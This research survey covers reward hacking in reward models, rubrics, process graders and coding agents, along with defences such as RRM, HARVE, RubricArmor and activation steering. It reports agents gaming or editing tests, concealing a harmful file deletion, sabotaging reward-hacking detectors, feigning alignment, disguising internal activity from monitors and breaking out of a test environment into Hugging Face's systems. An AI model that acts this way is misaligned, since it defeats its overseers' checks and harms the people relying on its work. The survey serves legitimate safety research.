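Some defences try to make a reward model ignore features that accompany good answers without making them good. Robust reward-model training (RRM) does this by adding comparisons that mix answers from different prompts. For example, if people usually preferred the longer answer, RRM can pair a long, popular answer about tax law with a short answer to a question about cooking. It labels the tax answer the loser because it is off-topic for the cooking question, so length no longer predicts which answer wins.

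Suppose there are three added comparisons for each original one, and the longer answer wins 70% of the original comparisons and 50% of the added ones. It then wins 55% overall, and a reward model that used only length would give it an advantage of 0.20 instead of 0.85. But a flexible reward model could learn to distinguish relevant answers from off-topic ones and still prefer the longer of two relevant answers, because the original comparisons would still favour length.

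Lamparth and colleagues report that RRM raised a policy's length-corrected win rate after DPO from 33.5% to 52.5%, while its answers became shorter. The reward model's accuracy on reasoning comparisons fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. RRM's inventors attributed the drop to the type of task, not the method. The only feature of the policy's answers they tracked was length, one of the cues they wanted to remove.

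InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the reward model pass each answer through a compressed internal summary before scoring it. Training maximises

information about the preference − β · information about the answer

where β sets how strongly the model compresses. A detail that takes up space in the summary but doesn't help to predict people's choices is not worth keeping. This should make the score less sensitive to accidental features of the training answers. It doesn't remove a false cue that does predict people's choices, such as length or agreement with the user, because the first term rewards the model for keeping it. This may be one reason why InfoRM let the proxy reward climb to 2.90 in Wang and colleagues' comparison while the gold reward reached only 0.87.

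### Searching for exploits in advance

Adversarial training aims to find a reward model's errors before a policy exploits them. An attacker, usually another language model, searches for bad answers that get high scores. The developer adds them to the training data as the rejected answers in new comparisons, retrains the reward model and repeats the search. This can be much more efficient than collecting ordinary comparisons. In the example of one bad output in a million, only about two random pairs in a million would include a bad output, whereas picking the highest-scoring of a million sampled outputs would find one 63% of the time.

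A judge still has to tell an overrated answer from an excellent one, so the method can't correct mistakes that the judge also makes. But fixing one exploit may help fix others. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that a detector trained to recognise sycophantic exploits also recognised exploits based on length, and vice versa. When they optimised a policy to exploit only one of these weaknesses, it came to exploit the other too.

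### Editing the reward model directly

Retraining a reward model for every exploit is slow. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) corrected a reward model without further training. They first built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. These include invented authorities, missing steps in an argument, the removal of necessary caveats, and polished answers to a slightly different question.

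Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys prepared the good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to add a single flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The hacked answers averaged 1.01 times the length of the good ones, so a reward model could not succeed by preferring shorter text. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

Eight open reward models preferred the good answer between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time on average, but accuracy could vary widely between categories. One model with 3 billion parameters was right on every pair in one category of faulty reasoning, but on only 21% of pairs where the hacked answer was missing its caveats. A policy trained on that model's scores would probably learn to leave caveats out.

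HARVE relies on how these reward models calculate their score. The network turns an answer into a long list of numbers h, and the final layer computes the score as a weighted sum, w · h, with fixed weights w. For each pattern, HARVE takes the pairs that the reward model got wrong and averages the difference in h between the hacked and the good answer. This gives a direction in which answers move when they fool the model. HARVE then takes the part of w that lies along these directions, multiplies it by α, and subtracts the result from w.

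Suppose h has only two numbers, for accuracy and confident tone, and the weights w are (2, 1). A good answer at (1, 0) scores 2, and a hacked one at (0.5, 2) scores 3. The direction from the good answer to the hacked one is (−0.5, 2). With α = 1, the new weights are about (2.12, 0.53) and both answers score 2.12. With α = 1.25, the weights are about (2.15, 0.41), and the good answer scores 2.15 while the hacked one scores 1.90. In general, the edit multiplies the average score gap on the wrongly ranked pairs by 1 − α. Removing the direction completely (α = 1) therefore produces only a tie on average, which helps to explain why the best values of α for the eight models were all above 1, from 1.1 to 2.5.

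Liu and colleagues chose each model's three or four weakest professional patterns and used about a fifth of the professional pairs to find the directions. They compared HARVE with fine-tuning on the same hacked pairs mixed with ordinary comparisons, which is like a single round of adversarial training. Averaged over the eight models' published results, the reward models preferred the good answer this often:

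| Reward model | Patterns chosen for correction | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, five ordinary comparisons per hacked pair | 70% | 82% |
| HARVE | 86% | 81% |

The paper's summary gives a slightly smaller improvement for HARVE on the chosen patterns, 21.1 points. Fine-tuning helped less with those patterns but slightly more with the others. HARVE also had side effects on individual models. On the difficult part of RM-Bench, it raised one model's accuracy from 32% to 64% on chat questions but lowered it from 36% to 29% on mathematics. A direction that separates hacked legal answers from good ones can also carry useful information in another subject.

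These experiments compare fixed pairs of answers, so they show that the edit removes known weaknesses, but not how much optimisation the edited reward model can withstand. Training a policy against the model would favour any change in the answers that still raises the score, including kinds of change for which the benchmark has no examples.

### Repairing written criteria

Some developers use a rubric instead of a single learned score. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria that the answer meets. Policies can exploit rubrics too, by meeting the criteria as written without doing the task well. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer that also puts Paris in Asia would get full marks.

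*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts adversarial training to rubrics. In its method, RubricArmor, a language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect, and a third model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if several in a row bring no accepted revision.

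On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones and 74.0% for the best competing method. Repair worked best when the attacker wrote answers that met the rubric but had a deliberate defect. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when the answers had no deliberate defect, and to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

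Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO, using rubrics for 2,000 user questions. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. It raised the smallest policy's length-controlled win rate from 15.6% before training to 24.3%. Training with unrepaired rubrics raised it to 18.2%, and the best competing method raised it to 22.8%. The repaired rubrics are therefore better training targets, but the results cover only the finished policies, so they don't show how much longer a policy could train on them before quality fell. Yang and colleagues also warn that errors by the judge that confirms defects can end up in the rubric.

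*Rubric Dropout* randomly hides some of the rubric's criteria during training. If every criterion is equally likely to be hidden, each answer's average score stays the same, so the effect must come from how the policy learns. GRPO rescales the score differences between answers to the same prompt, so when a group of answers differs on only one criterion, that criterion alone can produce a full-strength update. If dropout hides it for the whole group, the answers tie and there is no update. This gives an easily faked criterion fewer chances to shape the policy. Dropout did better in the paper's experiments than POW3R, another method for limiting rubric hacking. But it can't add a requirement that is missing from the rubric.

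### Reward bias substitution

Correcting a bias removes one way of gaining reward, but training still pushes the policy to find others. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when optimisation shifts to another false cue and the true reward doesn't improve. A simplified version of the model in their proof shows how this can happen even if the correction is exact.

Suppose a reward model gives a points for each standard deviation of length and b points for each standard deviation of confidence. In the reference policy's answers, both features are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy raises average length and confidence by

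length: (a + ρb)/β  confidence: (b + ρa)/β

Let a, b and β all be 1, and suppose that longer answers tend to hedge more, so that ρ is −0.5. Both features then rise by 0.5. If the developer removes the reward for length, a becomes 0 and confidence rises by 1 instead. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for length had also been favouring hedging. If ρ were +0.5, the same correction would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1. The outcome depends on how the features are correlated in the policy's own answers, so a test on other answers can't predict it.

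Lamparth and colleagues' main experiment was the length penalty that made a model overconfident. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a strong reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times:

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Stated confidence | Accuracy on open-ended trivia | Multiple-choice accuracy |
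|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The model's confidence also became less informative. It expressed more confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one 72% of the time without the penalty, and 65% of the time with the strongest penalty. Sycophancy did not change measurably.

The strongest penalty clearly reduced accuracy, but the evidence that optimisation shifted towards confident-sounding answers is weaker. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the shorter answers earned more reward by sounding confident. They infer this from earlier findings that reward models score confident answers higher and hedged ones lower. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the lowest trivia accuracy runs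 from 29% to 52%.

They also retested two published corrections for length bias, using five reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. One correction, post-hoc reward calibration, estimates how scores rise with length across a whole dataset and subtracts that trend. Over all answers, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For one reward model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones.

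A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose two answers to a factual question have 50 and 60 words and both score 1, while two essays have 500 and 510 words and both score 5.5. Scores rise by 0.01 per word across the dataset, although length makes no difference within either prompt. Subtracting this trend leaves scores of 0.5 and 0.4 for the factual answers and the same for the essays. The overall correlation between length and score is now almost zero, but the shorter answer scores higher for both prompts.

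On general instructions, calibration made the chosen answers worse for two of the five reward models and better for two others. With one reward model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The second correction, by a team that included three of the same researchers, works much like HARVE. It finds and removes a direction in the network's final layer that corresponds to length. On general instructions, this weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four of them. For the fifth, the corrected model's choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected model's choices.

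A length penalty could shift optimisation towards sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. In their own training runs, however, the penalty didn't measurably favour sycophancy. They also cite a study in which a policy trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse requests.

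### Does any of these defences escape the problem?

The defences rest on different assumptions, and researchers have tested them under optimisation to very different degrees:

| Defence | What it assumes | What happened under optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | The models make different errors | Better best-of-n choices in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, but a lower gold peak than PPO in Wang and colleagues' |
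| Weight averaging | As for ensembles, and the models stay close together | No comparison with the other defences here |
| Worst correlated reward | The developer knows the correlation | Effect on true reward undetermined |
| Robust regret | The proxy's top-ranked answers are mostly good | Highest gold peak in its inventors' comparison, with a possible decline afterwards |
| RRM | False cues don't depend on the prompt | Higher win rate after DPO |
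| InfoRM | False cues don't help to predict people's choices | Lower gold peak than PPO in Wang and colleagues' comparison |
| Adversarial training | The search finds the exploits and a judge recognises them | Fine-tuning on hacked pairs tested only on fixed pairs |
| HARVE | Exploits lie along a few known directions | Main tests used only fixed pairs |
| RubricArmor | A judge can recognise defects that the rubric misses | Best finished policy on 13 of 15 measures |
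| Rubric dropout | The remaining criteria reward real quality | Did better than POW3R |

No change to the reward function has been shown to prevent substitution, where the policy shifts from exploiting one bias to exploiting another. Of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed, five showed true reward falling in at least one setting. Another twelve, including RRM and Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, showed an improvement in the optimised policy but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen, including the method based on correlated proxies, didn't isolate the effect on true reward.

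Substitution is a less direct problem for methods that don't target a particular cue. An ensemble, for instance, penalises any answer on which its members disagree, whether the cause is length, confidence or something nobody has identified. The policy can still move towards errors that the members share. HARVE removes several directions at once, which leaves the policy fewer alternatives to exploit, but only among the patterns its examples cover. A developer who tracks many features of the optimised policy can still rule out substitution only among those features.

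A correction can be worthwhile even if the policy substitutes another bias, because a policy with a mild bias may be much better than one with a serious bias. Lamparth and colleagues have a separate category for corrections that raise the true reward while increasing some other bias. To find out whether a harmful correction was too strong, they suggest applying it at several strengths between none and full, and measuring the true reward of the optimised policy each time. If some intermediate strength helps, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something that people valued, such as the extra detail in a longer answer.

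## What happens when capable agents are optimised against today's rewards?

Gao and colleagues' policies wrote one answer at a time for a reward model to score. Developers now also train models on long chains of reasoning, and on tasks where an agent runs commands and edits files. The rewards often come from models that grade each step, from written rubrics or from automatic tests. These are more specific than a general quality score, but they are still proxies. A programmatic check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it, although Wang and colleagues note in their survey that people often assume such checks are safe from reward hacking.

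### Grading each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, not just the result. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tests three open process reward models for mathematics under three levels of pressure. Two, from the Skywork series, estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and their reward is the estimate after the last step. The third, from the Qwen series, checks each step for mistakes, so its reward is the lowest step score.

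At the first level, the researchers only edited existing solutions. Rewording or padding them hardly changed the scores, as it should. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer fitted it, lowered the Qwen grader's score by 0.85 on average and the larger Skywork grader's by 0.45. Deleting the question lowered the scores by only 0.07 and 0.20 respectively, although nobody can tell whether a solution is right without the question.

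At the second level, they used the graders' own parameters to search for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the smallest grader's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked nearly as well on problems not used in the search. The larger Skywork grader's score barely changed, and the Qwen grader's score fell. Each test used only eight solutions.

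The third level was ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, with a process reward model as its only source of reward. With the small Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 or 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The reward depended on the lowest-scoring step, so a response whose only step contained no mistake received full reward.

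The grader that had held up against the deliberate search failed most completely in training. A likely reason is that the search could only add text to a solution that still contained its error, whereas the policy could leave out the mathematics.

Tiwari and colleagues also reworded the Skywork-trained policy's solutions while keeping their content. The average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.64 during training, and rewording cut it to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest isn't evidence of better mathematics either, since accuracy stayed near zero. The policy was probably too weak to solve many of these problems, which left exploitation as the easiest way to gain reward. A stronger policy might have become more accurate before it got worse.

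### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

A rubric usually adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can then make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 4 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of four background facts. An answer with all four facts but no mention of an ambulance scores 8 out of 12, while an answer that gives the ambulance advice and one fact scores 6.

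The model that checks the criteria can also be wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, once with a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies judged the same answers against the same rubrics, in place of a gold reward. At every checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit, and measured the share that all three judges rejected:

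| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judges before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| New credits that all judges rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that all judges rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell | 0.316 at the end, still rising |

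With the weak checker, the proxy reward kept rising while the judges' version of the reward levelled off. By step 450, the policy had lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench. The second row helps explain this familiar rise and fall. Most of what the policy learned early in training was real, but by the end, nearly two-thirds of its new medical credits were for things it hadn't done.

The checkers made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it only implied the required point, or when it was on the right topic but said something different. The weak checker made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, which makes combining checkers in an ensemble look less promising.

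Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric, its behaviour with and without the rubric should become more alike. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the judges' reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used as a warning sign. The evidence comes from one run per setting, and a policy that closely follows a bad rubric would still score well on this measure.

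In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) take a more controlled approach by planting known biases in the judge, which lets them identify when a policy starts to exploit one.

The rubrics themselves left things out, so even a perfect checker wouldn't have solved the problem. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the medical policy trained with the strong checker to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

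About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. Repairs like RubricArmor's add missing criteria one at a time, with no obvious point at which the list would be complete. No people compared the answers, so the judges' biases may have affected the size of the decline. The link between the decline and the rubrics' one-sided weights is also only a correlation.

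### Why a passing test is also a proxy

A test gives a clear pass or fail, but a test suite checks only a sample of what a program should do. A program that gives the wrong result on 5% of inputs has a 36% chance of passing 20 randomly chosen tests. If a developer keeps the programs that pass, some of them will be faulty programs that passed by chance.

An agent that can read the tests can deliberately get full reward for a program that is useless to the person who asked for it. It can write a program that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected results, or it can edit the tests.

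*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work.

When a reference policy cheats this often and cheating scores better than honest work, usual protections such as a KL penalty or a small n in best-of-n sampling do little good. In the earlier examples, errors were so rare that a policy had to move a long way from the reference to exploit them. If the reference policy cheats in a third of its attempts, a policy that always cheats can be only log 3, or about 1.1 nats, away from it, and a best-of-10 sample would include at least one cheat 98% of the time.

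The cheating rate also depends heavily on what agents see. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had won acceptance, 94% of agents cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. When agents then faced new problems with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Nobody retrained the agents between rounds, so these differences came entirely from the information they had been shown.

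### How often do current agents cheat?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 private scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

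The tracker's home page gives the rates for three of the models below. The rates for the other three come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
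| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Greater capability doesn't inevitably bring more cheating, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the newest flagship models and is at the top of the table, where the rates are lowest. Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8% to 63%. So training choices probably matter a great deal, such as whether developers fix exploitable tasks before training on them and whether they penalise the cheating they find.

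The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view from cybersecurity tests in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text without breaking the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes its conclusion that this behaviour depends substantially on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, each with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so there is no clear trend across the three releases. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%.

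However, Forkast reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before. Capability can make new exploits available even if training determines how often an agent uses them. For the simpler exploits in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, the size of the policy made little difference. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started with about 39% of their new credits wrong, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points for each.

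Gray Swan's comparison can't show which training choices worked, because the models differ in many ways at once. Testing a choice would require training the same model twice and changing only that choice. The averages also don't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in each, but a developer would respond to those two cases very differently.

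A low score on one test is also weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, an earlier relative of the model at the top of the table, attempted forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did in simulated tests with Astra's cyber safeguards switched off.

All these rates depend on someone noticing the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at this, and therefore plants detectable exploits in the tasks so that software can record when an agent uses one. Asking the agent doesn't work well either, since AISI found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules.

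### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which gives a reason to worry about more than wasted time when an agent games a unit test. They took a pretrained language model, taught it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and trained it in real programming environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. One cheat was to make a program exit with a success signal before any test could fail.

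The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

After ordinary RLHF on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent. Preventing it from cheating during training helped, as did more varied safety training. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, also helped. The model kept cheating, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The proposed explanation is that a language model learns from its training text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission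 to cheat weakens the association.

The researchers had supplied the cheats and chosen environments where those cheats worked, so the study shows that this spread can happen but not how often. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 study from Anthropic with a similar result. In reward learning, an error in the proxy can therefore cause damage beyond the tasks where it occurs, and a curve of true reward on those tasks would miss that damage.

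### Defences that act on the agent

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place and changes what the model learns from it. Other defences work after training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) altered an agent's internal activity while it was working. They averaged the numbers that represent the text inside the model, once over passages where the agent cheated and once over passages where it declined to. Subtracting the second average from the first and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction v that points towards cheating.

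Their gentlest method caps the activity along that direction:

new activity = activity − max(0, p − τ) · v

where p is how far the current activity lies along v, and τ is a threshold. If τ is 3 and p is 5, the cap brings p back down to 3. If p is 1, nothing changes, so most of the agent's reasoning goes on as before.

Without a defence, Qwen3.5-27B cheated on 27% of programming problems whose tests had been deliberately corrupted so that a program could pass only by cheating. Capping reduced this to 3% or less. The best method added a direction, found by optimisation, throughout the model's reasoning. It eliminated cheating in this experiment, and the model solved 82% of the uncorrupted problems, up from 75%. After some retuning, the same approach also reduced reward hacking on questions unrelated to programming.

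Putting rules against reward hacking in the prompt did almost as well, at 2%, so the more elaborate method had little left to improve in this test. Meek and colleagues expect such rules to become less effective in very long tasks or when agents get contradictory instructions, which is plausible. They studied one model, mostly on one kind of task, using few transcripts and relying on an AI judge for labels.

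This approach makes the agent less inclined to exploit the reward model instead of correcting the model as HARVE does, so nobody has to find every error in the reward. But the method needs some internal sign that the agent is cheating. There may be no such sign when a policy has merely drifted into writing long, fact-filled medical answers because a rubric rewarded them.

The detector is also a proxy, and Meek and colleagues avoided training the model against it because capable models can learn to disguise their internal activity. Rewarding an agent for keeping p low could produce an agent that cheats while keeping p low.

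### Is this adversarial Goodhart?

Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate the measure itself. Some of the newer failures also don't require that ability. Tiwari and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning found its exploits "without adversarial intent". The one-sentence solutions and the overlong medical answers scored well, so training made them more common. These are extremal and causal failures, much like those in older experiments.

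Agents that rewrite tests or tamper with a scorer are different, because they interfere with the measure itself. In a serious case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Meek and colleagues, citing METR's investigation, attribute this largely to misconfigured training environments that the agents had hacked for reward. Hacking those environments resembles breeding cobras to collect a bounty on them.

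In Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter case, an agent uses the measure's errors for some purpose of its own. The sabotage in Anthropic's experiment comes close, since a model that weakens a detector of reward hacking is protecting more than its score on the current task. Researchers can only infer such a purpose from what the model does and writes, and in this experiment they had set up the conditions for the sabotage. Still, that behaviour is hard to describe as mere selection of noisy scores.

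Today's agents reach adversarial Goodhart at least sometimes, and the 2022 curves are a poor guide to it because they predict a fairly smooth rise and fall. An agent that finds a way to set its own score can go in one step from doing honest work to getting the maximum score for worthless work. A more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this, because the score no longer depends on the work.
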